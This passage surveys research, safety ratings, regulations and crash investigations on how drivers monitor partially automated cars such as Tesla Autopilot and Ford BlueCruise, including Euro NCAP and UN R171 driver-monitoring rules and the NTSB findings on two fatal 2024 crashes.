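*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) compares where the same driver looked just before and just after switching Autopilot off, using 290 cases on highways in which there was no emergency. With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time. Their most frequent and longest glances were down or towards the centre of the dashboard for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22% of these lasted more than two seconds. They made fewer off-road glances that help with driving, and they did not make up for this by looking at the road for longer between glances.

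A car at 70 mph covers 63 metres in two seconds. Research on ordinary driving has found that looking away for more than two seconds out of six roughly doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash. The risk with Autopilot may be different, because lane centring prevents the car from drifting while the driver looks down. Lane centring does not help, however, if the system has failed to detect a stationary car.

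In another MIT study, *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, 16 Tesla owners looked down and at the central screen more as soon as they switched Autopilot on in free-flowing highway traffic, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. Both stayed at those levels until the drivers were about to switch Autopilot off.

These owners seem to have decided that they could relax as soon as the car was steering. This does not look like the vigilance decrement, which develops gradually. Rest breaks might help with a gradual decline but would do little for somebody who stops watching in the first minute. The Volvo and Tesla newcomers changed over weeks, so people may first learn to trust a system and later relax as soon as they switch it on.

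Drivers behave similarly on ordinary roads with junctions, where more can go wrong. Anderson, Glaser and Klauer (2024), in *Evaluation of Eyes Off Road During L2 Activation on Uncontrolled Access Roadways*, compared 771 half-minute clips of 12 Tesla drivers around Washington, DC. Level 2 assistance was on in some clips and available but off in the others. When it was on, drivers looked away more often and for longer, and had their hands off the wheel more.

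### 8,729 difficult situations without a recorded lapse

Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). They examined 18,928 occasions on which Autopilot was switched off and identified 8,729 "tricky situations", in which something on the road posed a challenge. Several people reviewed each situation until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time, and they judged that every driver had. Fridman's team called this "functional vigilance".

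*MIT Study*, a summary by Rei on the news site Slashdot, breaks down a slightly lower total of 8,682 cases. Drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of them and reacted quickly to it in 4.5%. The other 4.9% fell into neither category, and no case involved a slow response or a missed hazard.

This is evidence that drivers often know where Autopilot struggles and resume control early. It is consistent with the glance studies, because a driver can look down more on an empty stretch and still look up before a junction or roadworks. The problem is hazards that give no advance clue, like the broken-down car in the opening example.

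The main weakness is how the cases entered the sample. Each one began with Autopilot being switched off, apparently almost always by a driver who had noticed something. There was no disengagement to examine if a driver overlooked a hazard and Autopilot dealt with it, or if both overlooked it and nothing happened to be in the way. The method could have detected drivers who reacted late, so the absence of late reactions provides some information, but it could hardly have detected drivers who did not react at all.

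Because the sample is made up of successful interventions, it cannot measure the earlier model's *h*, the chance that a person misses a hazard that the machine has also missed. In a random sample of hazards, no misses in 8,729 would imply, with 95% confidence, a true miss rate below about 1 in 2,900. In the model, a supervisor that reliable would make even a mediocre machine very safe.

The lack of crashes in the data is not much help either. According to Rei's summary, participants drove 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them (about 181,000 km) on Autopilot. At the earlier illustrative rate of one crash per 2 million km, a person driving by hand would have only about a 9% chance of crashing over that distance.

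In The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats*, Edward Niedermeyer criticised MIT's choice of drivers. MIT had checked borrowers of its cars for criminal records and bad driving, and had given them more training than a normal buyer gets. It had recruited owners partly through online forums, where Tesla enthusiasts gather. Niedermeyer argued that these enthusiasts, some of them probably shareholders, would drive carefully for a study that might make Autopilot look good. He disclosed that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter and admitted that this had affected his view.

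The point about enthusiasts is reasonable, since early owners may know the system's limits better than people who later buy a Tesla as an ordinary family car. The idea that they were performing for the cameras is less convincing, because Mueller's participants also knew cameras were filming them, and one still had 12 lockouts in a month.

According to Niedermeyer, Fridman's team itself suggested that Autopilot's imperfections might have kept drivers vigilant. Drivers met a tricky situation about every 13 miles on Autopilot, so they had constant practice. Experiments on complacency suggest that people monitor a machine less well when it is consistently reliable. The favourable result may therefore apply only to the Autopilot of that period, and drivers using a better system could be less vigilant.

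### Hands-free systems and Full Self-Driving (Supervised)

General Motors' Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and uses a camera to check that they are watching the road. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) recorded how 14 drivers responded on real roads when the system switched itself off and asked them to resume control. The conference version, *Drivers’ Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, describes tracking how drivers' visual attention and control of the car changed from moment to moment. Fridman's sample mostly depended on drivers noticing something, whereas each case in this study began with the system switching itself off. The study still leaves out hazards that the system failed to detect.

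Tesla has published a far larger dataset on Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in *Article 39*, part of its case for exemptions from European rules. One exemption would let the car start a lane change even if it had just warned the driver about inattention. In late 2025, North American customers made 513 million lane changes with the system. The car had issued an attention warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of them, which Tesla presents as proof that drivers are highly attentive.

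But seven seconds is short, so 2.5% would mean a warning about every four and a half minutes if warnings were equally likely at any moment. Drivers may well pay more attention just before a lane change, so warnings could be more frequent at other times. The figure also leaves out any inattention that Tesla's own monitoring fails to detect.

Tesla also compared where its European engineering drivers looked in the five seconds before a lane change. Before moving right, 91.8% made at least one relevant check with the system on, compared with 81.4% when driving by hand. For moves to the left, the figures were 92.4% and 90.7%. Tesla concludes that supervising the system improves awareness. But these drivers were trained employees, and a glance at the car's screen counted as a check, although the screen would not show anything the car had failed to detect.

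In Tesla's fleet data, drivers on American highways had a third as many fatigue events with the system on, 0.44 per 1,000 miles compared with 1.34 by hand. This goes against the idea that supervision makes people drowsy. Letting the car steer may make a long drive less tiring, or people may use the system more by day. Tesla says that the data do not control for time of day, which is a serious gap in a comparison of sleepiness. An independent study that followed the same drivers at the same hours would be much more convincing.

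### Why takeover systems are so hard to observe

Drivers look away from the road many times on every trip, so a dozen people can produce thousands of examples in a month, but drivers almost never lose consciousness. In the earlier illustration, incapacitation caused five crashes per billion kilometres. At that rate, researchers could expect one case in about 10,000 studies with the same mileage as Mueller's, or from following about 13,000 drivers for a year at 15,000 km each. The true rate is uncertain, and drivers fall asleep more often than they have heart attacks. But even if incapacitation were 100 times as common, 130 drivers would produce about one case a year.

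A normal-sized study could still observe the warnings that a takeover system gives to healthy drivers. If these occurred once per 100,000 km, as in the earlier example, the roughly 520,000 km in Fridman's data would contain about five. Researchers could see whether drivers understood the warning, how they cancelled it and whether they later turned the system off.

In the 16 Autopilot lockouts, the car slowed down after the driver had ignored a series of warnings, much as in Toyota's takeover system, so they give a rough idea of when such a system might act. The lockouts happened about once every 760 miles, and Mueller and colleagues attribute them to prolonged disengagement from driving. A takeover function that relies on ignored hands-off warnings may therefore act mostly on conscious drivers who are distracted or holding the wheel too still. This should be less of a problem when the driver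 steers by hand, because ordinary steering keeps producing the force that the sensor detects.

Manufacturers are better placed than researchers to observe real emergencies. Tesla logged about 25 billion miles of manual driving in North America in 2025 in cars with active safety features. At the illustrative rate, that distance would include around 200 incapacitated drivers. A manufacturer with a fleet of that size could record every emergency stop, but somebody would have to find out whether the driver had been ill, asleep or ignoring the alarms. Like Fridman's data, the log would also omit unconscious drivers whom the system failed to recognise. Researchers would have to find those drivers by investigating crashes.

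## Tests and rules for monitoring the driver

Driver monitoring is meant to make human supervision reliable by having the car check that the driver is paying attention. In the earlier model, it should lower *h*, the chance that the driver fails to correct one of the machine's mistakes. How much it can lower *h* depends on what the sensors measure and how soon the car responds to a lapse.

### Torque, touch and cameras

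A torque sensor in the steering system measures how hard somebody is turning the wheel. This is a poor guide to attention, as the reminders in the Autopilot study showed. Touch sensors in the rim respond to the electrical properties of skin, so they can detect a hand resting still. Cameras estimate where the head and eyes are pointing and how far the eyelids are open, usually with infrared light so they also work at night.

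| Sensor | What it measures | What it cannot tell | What it may accept as attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Turning force on the wheel | Whether a still hand is on the wheel, or where the driver is looking | A nudge from a knee |
| Touch | Contact with the rim | Where the driver is looking | A hand on the wheel while the driver reads a phone |
| Camera | Head position, gaze and eyelids | What the driver has understood | Eyes on the road while the driver is thinking about work |

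Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the driver turns the head and the eyes follow, from "lizard" movements, in which mainly the eyes move. A camera that tracks only the head will miss a driver who faces forward and looks down at a phone. Euro NCAP calls a system degraded if it loses track of the eyes but can still follow the head, because it can no longer identify lizard movements.

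Sunglasses interfere with driver monitoring only if they block the light that the camera uses. Euro NCAP therefore measures how much light a lens lets through at the camera's wavelength. Glasses that look black to the human eye may be transparent to an infrared camera, and the reverse is also possible.

### Euro NCAP's criteria for distraction and sleep

Euro NCAP's criteria for 2026 cover several kinds of lapse, whether or not the car is steering itself.

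| Driver's state | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road lasting 3 to 4 seconds |
| Short distraction | Looks away that add up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds |
| Phone use | Repeated looks at a phone, in a set list of positions |
| Drowsiness | A score above 7 on the nine-point Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, or an equivalent |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds |
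| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more |

The cumulative criterion detects drivers who look away from the road often but only briefly each time. Somebody who repeatedly reads a phone for two seconds and then watches the road for three would never meet the criterion for a long distraction. But after 22 seconds, they would have looked at the phone for a total of ten seconds, and the car should then give a warning. Manufacturers may use a different detection method if it works as well.

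The phone-use tests have two levels of difficulty. In the basic tests, the phone is in places such as the driver's lap or beside a knee. In the advanced tests, the driver holds it against the upper part of the wheel or in front of the instruments or windscreen, and looks at it by moving only the eyes. Phone use is harder to detect in the advanced tests because the driver's gaze is close to where an attentive driver would look.

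For a distraction such as phone use, a manufacturer earns half the points if the car warns the driver. To earn the other half, the car must also adjust its backup systems. Its forward collision warning or automatic emergency braking must act at least 0.2 seconds earlier than for an attentive driver, a time in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 5.6 metres. The car must also be ready to prevent a lane departure.

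When a driver looks at the mirrors or instruments for a long time, a car earns Euro NCAP points only for adjusting its backup systems, not for warning the driver. This is sensible because drivers should not get a warning for checking their mirrors, but they still need the backup in case a car ahead brakes while they look away.

Manufacturers that provide both responses may also let the driver acknowledge the first distraction warning and silence the rest for that journey, while the more sensitive backup stays on. Silencing the warnings should stop some drivers from switching off the whole system in annoyance, but it also removes the interruptions, which the vigilance experiments suggest are more useful than instructions to pay attention.

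### Extra conditions for cars with assisted driving

Euro NCAP grades supervised driving systems separately from its star ratings, but a poor system can now lower a car's safety rating too. Under Euro NCAP's *Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), a car that offers such a system, even as an optional extra, must score at least 50% each for driver monitoring and "driving collaboration" while the system is on. Otherwise, it gets none of the 25 driver-monitoring points in the main safety rating.

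The monitoring score consists of 5 points for detecting hands on the wheel and 20 for detecting distraction. Torque sensing alone earns none of the 5, and it cannot earn the other 20 because it does not detect where the driver is looking. A car whose supervised system relies only on a torque sensor therefore loses all 25 points in the safety rating. A camera-based system can pass without detecting hands.

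Driving collaboration measures whether the driver can steer without forcing the wheel or switching the system off. In one test, the car travels at 72 km/h and steers as if around a pothole, staying within its lane. In another, it goes about half a metre over the lane line. The system gets 5 points if the driver needs little force to override it, and 20 more if it keeps assisting during the pothole manoeuvre and resumes by itself after a lane change. A system must earn the 20 points to pass, because 5 out of 25 is not enough.

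Letting drivers make small corrections without switching the system off may matter as much as monitoring them, because it makes it easier to intervene early. In the Leeds simulator, touching the brake switched the system off, which gave drivers a reason to wait before acting on a suspicion.

Euro NCAP also limits the credit for better automation. A system's "assistance competence" score is the lower of its scores for how well the car drives and how well it keeps the driver engaged. A system with 90 points for driving and 60 for engagement gets 60, so improving the driving alone would not raise its score. This rule follows from the research on overreliance.

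It is therefore odd that Euro NCAP lets cars warn later about a long distraction when the system is on. A car that normally warns after 3 seconds may wait up to 4.5 seconds, and at 100 km/h it travels 125 metres in that time. The normal timing must still apply in at least one kind of situation where attention is critical, such as complex traffic.

A system can earn 4 bonus points, within the limit of 20, for a lockout that lasts the rest of the journey after about three distractions within half an hour. The system's name also affects the engagement score. A name containing "assist" earns 10 points, a neutral name earns 5, and a name that suggests more automation than the car provides, such as one containing "auto" or "pilot", earns none.

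### The IIHS safeguard ratings

IIHS rates only the safeguards around supervised driving systems, not how well the cars drive. For a good rating, a system has to monitor the driver's gaze and hands, escalate its alerts quickly, and lock out a driver who ignores them. The driver must initiate or confirm lane changes, and the system must not work with the seat belt unfastened or automatic emergency braking switched off.

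In the first ratings, published in March 2024, IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems poor, including Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and BlueCruise. It rated General Motors' Super Cruise and one of Nissan's two systems marginal, a Lexus system acceptable, and none good.

These ratings measure whether a car has features that experts expect to help, and don't measure how often its drivers crash. Some of the requirements are better supported than others. There is good evidence that torque sensors fail to detect inattentive drivers, but much less evidence that a driver who confirms a lane change has checked the next lane. The ratings also apply only to the software that IIHS tested, and a manufacturer can change the timing of alerts with an update.

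### UN Regulation No 171, step by step

Euro NCAP and IIHS can only reward manufacturers for good driver monitoring, but UN Regulation No 171 makes it a condition of approval in the countries that apply the regulation. UNECE requires supervised driving systems to monitor both the driver's hands and gaze. A system may start only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the monitoring works. Looking at the dashboard or instrument panel counts as looking away.

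The original 2024 version sets two timetables for the warnings at speeds above 10 km/h. The times below are the latest allowed, counted from when the driver lets go of the wheel or looks away.

| Step | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s, a visual signal | 5 s, normally a visual signal with a sound or vibration |
| Escalated request | 15 s, with a sound or vibration | 8 s, more intense |
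| Order to resume control | None required | 13 s |
| The system starts to stop the car | 25 s | 18 s |

If the camera confirms that the driver is watching the road, the system can delay the first hands-on request by another five seconds. The stop may then begin as late as 30 seconds after the driver lets go. At 100 km/h, a car travels 500 metres in the 18 seconds allowed for a driver who is looking away and 833 metres in 30 seconds. Manufacturers may skip steps or act sooner.

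A driver satisfies a hands-on request by putting a hand on the wheel. To satisfy an eyes-on request, the driver must look back at a relevant area for long enough to suit the situation, but the minimum is only 0.2 seconds. Read literally, this rule would let a driver look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely, watching the road for only 4% of the time. UNECE requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short looks away but lets them choose how. Euro NCAP sets a much clearer limit of 10 seconds looking away in a 30-second period.

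If the driver never responds, the system must activate the Risk Mitigation Function of UN Regulation No 79. If the car can change lanes on its own initiative or after the driver confirms, it must also be able to change lanes during the emergency stop on a highway, towards a slower or emergency lane where possible and safe.

The last step is therefore a takeover function inside a supervised driving system. The driver normally supervises the system, but after 18 to 30 seconds without a response, the system takes over. The regulators evidently did not want to rely on a driver who might be asleep or unconscious. But Regulation No 171 guarantees this protection only when the supervised system is on.

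The takeover function also acts far too late to help with an undetected broken-down car, and the assisted vehicle may even hit that car while stopping.

The rule on lockouts is weak. A manufacturer only has to disable the system until the next engine start if prolonged inattention has led to more than one of these emergency stops. A driver could ignore every warning until the car began to stop, and then switch the system back on. Euro NCAP gives a bonus for a much earlier lockout, after about three ordinary distractions.

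### The dispute over hands-off driving

Later versions of the regulation let drivers do less. The first set of amendments allows systems to omit hands-on requests and to start manoeuvres such as lane changes themselves (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171*, 2024). These amendments became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). The second set covers manoeuvres that the system starts away from highways and while it withholds hands-on requests (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171*, 2026). It also strengthens driver monitoring, and the UN's administrative committee adopted it in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*).

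The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels-based campaign group, opposed both changes from the start. Its paper *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* (Mütze, 2024) argues that drivers already rely too much on systems that require hands on the wheel, and that automating more of the task is likely to make this worse. It adds that regulators then need a camera to check that the driver is supervising the system, and that the camera cannot tell whether the driver is thinking about the road.

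Mütze also argues that the driver would carry an unfair share of the responsibility. On a motorway, a Level 2 system that steers hands-free and changes lanes by itself looks to an ordinary person much like a Level 3 system. But the driver may stop watching only at Level 3, and at Level 2 remains responsible for a manoeuvre the car chose. ETSC wants manufacturers to develop Level 3 instead, and regulators to prohibit the extra Level 2 functions until scientists agree they are safe.

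The fairness argument is persuasive, but changing who is liable would not by itself prevent a crash. Level 3 is also much harder to build. And a strict demand for scientific agreement could block takeover systems too, since nobody has good statistics on their benefits. Mütze avoids this problem by accepting brief system-initiated manoeuvres in an emergency, and gives the Risk Mitigation Function as an example. ETSC objects to the supervised design when it automates ordinary driving for comfort.

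The Volvo and Tesla studies suggest that hands are a poor measure of attention, which is the best argument for hands-off driving. A car that requires drivers to watch the road but not to hold the wheel could be safer than one that does the opposite. However, this argument supports adding a camera while keeping the hands-on rule, since holding the wheel helped drivers respond to a silent failure in the experiment by Hussain and colleagues.

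Germany, the Netherlands and the UK argued in January 2025 that the first amendments contained the technical requirements needed to make these functions safe, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They wanted hands-free systems to meet those requirements instead of being approved under the older steering rules. This is a reasonable way to close a loophole, but meeting technical requirements does not show that drivers supervise well.

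The lack of such evidence came up at a UN working party in January 2026. The minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* record that China's representative asked whether anyone had shown the earlier versions to be safe enough before they were extended, and Norway's asked something similar. The task force's chair replied that each set of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. This reply explains why the rules changed but does not answer the question. The working party's chair said it would welcome safety data from all delegations.

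Norway also warned that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring these systems too close to automated driving. In May its expert asked what safety benefit a further proposal would bring. That proposal introduces the category of "highway-like roads", which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) defines as roads with at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier between directions of travel, and no crossings or junctions at road level.

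System-initiated lane changes raise a separate timing problem. Drivers who command a lane change have at least thought about it, though they may not have checked the mirror. When the system initiates the change, they have to notice the plan, check it and object in time. UNECE's original text provides for at least three seconds' notice where possible. A driver who has been looking elsewhere may need about seven seconds to understand the traffic, so the notice is enough only for a driver already paying attention.

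### Approval of Tesla's system in Europe

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) has made this dispute a political one. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved the system on 10 April 2026, as the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026) notes. The approval combines UN Regulation No 171 with exemptions under Article 39, an EU procedure for new technology that existing rules do not cover. The approval was provisional and at first applied only in the Netherlands. Ford had already used Article 39 for hands-off driving with BlueCruise on motorways.

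According to RDW, sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and that their hands are free to resume control at once, though the hands need not be on the wheel. A persistently inattentive driver is temporarily locked out of the system. RDW concluded that this continuous monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". After a parliamentary debate in June, however, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* made the weaker claim that it was "at least as safe as" the others.

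RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own, on tracks and public roads, and checked Tesla's statistical analysis. It also used data from 1.8 million km of driving in Europe and compared test vehicles using the system with recent Teslas without it. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla's programme included more than 13,000 ride-alongs with customers and 4,500 track scenarios.

Such tests can show how often the machine makes mistakes, but they are much less useful for predicting how an owner will supervise it after a year. Drivers in test vehicles know they are testing something, and customers on a ride-along have no time to become complacent. RDW says that the European and American versions are not comparable, so Tesla's much larger American dataset cannot establish how owners in Europe will supervise the system.

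RDW reports that nearly 40,000 equipped Teslas have driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". At the earlier illustrative rate of one crash per 2 million km, manual drivers would have had about 12 crashes over that distance. Zero crashes would be impressive if "relevant" covered every crash, but RDW does not define the word or say how much of the distance was driven with the system on. It has made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly, which should eventually produce better evidence.

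Other governments have begun to support the system. According to Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (2026), Germany's transport minister backed rapid approval across the EU, and Tesla offered to rename the system Tesla Assisted Driving. That name is much less misleading. Euronews' *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving ahead of EU vote* (2026) reports that Finland approved the system in November.

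The EU has not yet decided whether to approve Tesla's system. The European Commission postponed the meeting of national representatives to 15 December, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026), and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says a vote is possible then. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission wants safety-related changes before it grants EU-wide approval.

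### Distraction and impairment rules in the EU, the US and China

The EU also requires monitoring in cars that people drive by hand. Under its General Safety Regulation, new car models have needed a distraction warning since July 2024, and all new cars since July 2026. At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn a driver who looks down for 3.5 seconds, for instance at a phone in the lap. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is six seconds. The 3.5-second limit is stricter than the five seconds that UN Regulation No 171 allows when the car is steering itself.

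A separate EU rule requires a drowsiness warning, which can rely on steering behaviour instead of a camera. Together, the two rules require manufacturers to fit much of the sensing that a takeover system needs, but neither requires the car to stop if the driver does not respond.

The United States has gone further in legislation. In the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, Congress told the transport department to require technology in new cars that passively detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. The final rule was due in November 2024. The road safety agency NHTSA asked for public comments on possible approaches in January 2024, but the rule is now two years overdue. Manufacturers will have two to three years to comply after NHTSA issues the rule.

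False interventions are part of the difficulty. Suppose that a detector wrongly stops a sober driver on one trip in 10,000. A country with 200 million drivers who each make three trips a day would have about 60,000 false stops every day, even though each driver would be stranded only about once every nine years. Weaker evidence could justify a warning or a more sensitive emergency brake, because a mistake would inconvenience the driver much less. Euro NCAP takes this approach and gives 2 points for detecting impairment from alcohol or drugs and responding to it.

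In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems that would require them to monitor both the driver's hands and gaze. In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working party that the country was still developing the standard and was closely watching Regulation No 171.

### Eyes on the road without understanding

Even perfect gaze monitoring would miss many supervision failures. UNECE acknowledges that current monitoring cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement", in which a driver looks at the road without thinking about it. Most of the drivers who hit the obstacle on Volvo's test track had been watching the road, which shows that drivers can still crash when monitoring has succeeded in keeping their eyes on the road.

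Monitoring is simpler for a system that takes over from an incapacitated driver than for one that needs an attentive driver. The takeover system must detect that a person cannot drive, and closed eyes and a slumped head are fairly direct signs of this, although they can mislead. A supervised driving system must assess whether the driver understands the situation and is ready to act, which neither gaze nor posture shows reliably.

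A more advanced system could compare the driver's gaze with the objects the car has detected, and warn a driver who had not looked at a pedestrian near the kerb, for example. This would probably be better than checking only that the eyes point forward. But the driver's supervision matters most when the car has failed to detect the pedestrian, and in that case the system cannot check whether the driver has looked at them.

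## Investigations of crashes and misuse

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph, eight days apart, and three people died. In both cases, Ford's monitoring system had classified the driver as attentive in the last five seconds before impact. The NTSB, which can recommend safety changes but not order them, published its report on the crashes on 31 March 2026. The agency recovered enough data to trace how the driver assistance, the driver and the monitoring system failed at the same time.

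### San Antonio

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit is 70 mph. A Honda CR-V was stopped ahead in the same lane. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was in view for the last 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. Neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked or steered before the crash, which killed the Honda's driver.

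The Mach-E's driver had bought the car new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles and showed no sign of intoxication. The driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. The car recorded where the driver looked before the impact:

| Time before impact | Where the driver looked |
|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | Central screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 s | Road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | Central screen |
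| 1.6 to 1.2 s | Road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | Central screen |
| 0.2 s to impact | Road |

When the driver first looked at the road, they had about a quarter of a second to start braking at 5 metres per second squared and still stop in time. Harder braking or a swerve might have worked after that, but 0.4 seconds is very little time to realise that a car ahead is not moving. In a laboratory study that the NTSB cites, people who saw brief clips of road scenes missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the clips contained one.

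A glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds reset BlueCruise's five-second distraction timer, so the driver could spend four of the last five seconds looking at the screen without triggering an alert. A literal reading of the UN rule on eyes-on requests would allow the same weakness.

A system that added up the driver's glances away from the road would have detected the problem. The NTSB calculates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, and Euro NCAP's limit is 10. But another warning might not have prevented the crash, because the driver had already received two, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, for longer lapses. At the second warning, the Honda was about 270 metres ahead and there was still time to stop. The driver presumably looked up long enough to end the alert and then went back to the map.

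A woman driving a Chevrolet by hand had come up behind the same Honda and avoided it with a quick lane change between 5 and 15 seconds before the crash, by her own estimates. This is only one case, but it supports the NTSB's view that an attentive person could have avoided the Honda.

The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped. Its driver had heart disease and a blood alcohol level about four times Texas's legal limit, high enough to make some people unconscious. If the driver had passed out, the crash involved both failures that the two designs have to handle, an incapacitated driver in the Honda and an inattentive driver supervising the assistance system in the other vehicle. A takeover system might have prevented the crash by moving the Honda onto the 10-foot-wide right shoulder, but one that stopped it in its lane would have left it in the same danger.

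### Philadelphia

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a Mach-E travelling at 72.4 mph hit a Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The Elantra driver had stopped to help after a Toyota Prius broke down ahead in the left lane. The impact pushed the Elantra into the Prius and killed the Prius driver, who was standing in the road, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of the car.

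The Mach-E's driver told police the car was in "auto drive". The NTSB estimates the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08, and a blood test also detected cannabis. For the last five seconds before the crash, the monitoring system recorded with high confidence that the driver's eyes were on the road. However, a picture the system's camera took two seconds before impact shows the driver holding what looks like a phone.

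Investigators recreated the driver's position in another Mach-E and found that the system counted looking at a phone in the driver's line of sight as looking through the windscreen. The camera faced the driver, so it could measure gaze direction but could not detect an object between the driver and the road. The investigators never had access to the driver's phone, so they could conclude only that the driver had probably been using it.

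Speed made the hazard much harder to avoid. Because of the road's curve and slope, drivers could see the Elantra only from about 160 metres away. To stop before reaching it, a driver braking at 5 metres per second squared had 1.7 seconds to notice it and start braking at 72 mph, compared with almost six seconds at 45 mph. Another car may have blocked the view for part of that time before swerving around the Elantra. That car's driver reacted in time to avoid the stopped vehicles but lost control and hit the barriers.

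Ford offers a version of adaptive cruise control that adjusts to the speed limit, but BlueCruise worked without it. Drivers could set this feature to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. The NTSB inferred that the feature was off in Philadelphia, because the car was travelling 27 mph over the limit. Even if it had been on, it could have allowed the car to travel through the work zone at 65 mph.

### Automatic emergency braking in the two cars

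The NTSB criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise, when they are likely to be less attentive. But the braking system was on in both crashes and did not activate in either. In Philadelphia, the sensors detected the stationary Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0, and the confidence had to reach 5 before the car would brake.

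Both cars were running the first version of BlueCruise. According to ArcaMax, Ford says drivers must have emergency braking on to use version 1.4 or later. The requirement is an obvious improvement, but it would not have affected these two crashes.

Better emergency braking might have helped. From September 2029, a US rule will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the brakes must activate but need not prevent the collision. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it began emergency braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. The risk of serious or fatal injury would fall from about 76% to less than 1%. Emergency braking would give the same protection to people who drive by hand.

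### Probable causes and Ford's reply

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, likely by the navigation screen, which stemmed from overreliance on BlueCruise. The car's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane contributed. The agency found that the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, together with distraction, likely by a phone, and overreliance on the system. Speeding and Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise contributed.

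At Level 2, almost any crash into an undetected obstacle will involve a driver's failure, so it is not surprising that both lists begin with the driver. This leaves open whether another design would lead fewer drivers to fail, and most of the recommendations are about design.

In letters dated 14 April, NTSB (2026) made six new recommendations and asked for replies within 90 days:

- The US transport department should issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds and which safety functions must be on at the same time.
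- The road safety agency NHTSA should require Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer of serious crashes, to record what the assistance system was doing, and to have driver monitoring that detects repeated short glances and phones in the line of sight. (These are three separate recommendations.)
- Ford should correct the same weaknesses in its monitoring. It should also require emergency braking to be on during BlueCruise and allow less speeding. Both recommendations to Ford cover only new vehicles.

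The NTSB also repeated an earlier request for technology in all new cars that detects drunk drivers and prevents or limits their driving.

Ford told CarPro, a car-buying website, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol was a key factor in the crashes. Ford also said it would seriously consider the recommendations. The lack of defects is a weak defence, because the NTSB mainly criticised how Ford designed the system to work. The comment about alcohol is misleading for San Antonio, where the driver who had been drinking was in the stationary Honda.

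NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise, Shepardson reported for Reuters. NHTSA, which can order recalls, had three BlueCruise investigations pending at the time. It had upgraded its inquiry to an engineering analysis in January 2025, according to CBT News.

### Autopilot from 2016 to the recall

The NTSB had already criticised Tesla for similar problems. Its first investigation of a fatal Level 2 crash followed a 2016 collision in Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected force on the steering wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB then investigated Autopilot crashes in Culver City and Mountain View, California, and Delray Beach, Florida. The Mountain View driver had been playing a game on a phone. In every case,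 the NTSB found that the probable cause included inattention due to overreliance on Autopilot.

After Williston, the NTSB asked six carmakers to find a better measure of attention than steering force and to prevent people from using their systems on unsuitable roads. Ford was not one of them, because it did not yet make a Level 2 system. When Ford introduced BlueCruise, it included a gaze camera and limited hands-free driving to mapped motorways. BlueCruise therefore had both safeguards the NTSB had found missing at Williston, but two drivers using it still failed to respond to stationary cars. The camera was an improvement, but Ford's rules for interpreting its data removed much of the benefit.

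In December 2023, Tesla recalled nearly all of its cars on US roads, about 2 million, to make sure that drivers paid attention while using Autopilot. The recall was a software update that added more prominent alerts and stricter penalties for drivers who repeatedly ignored them.

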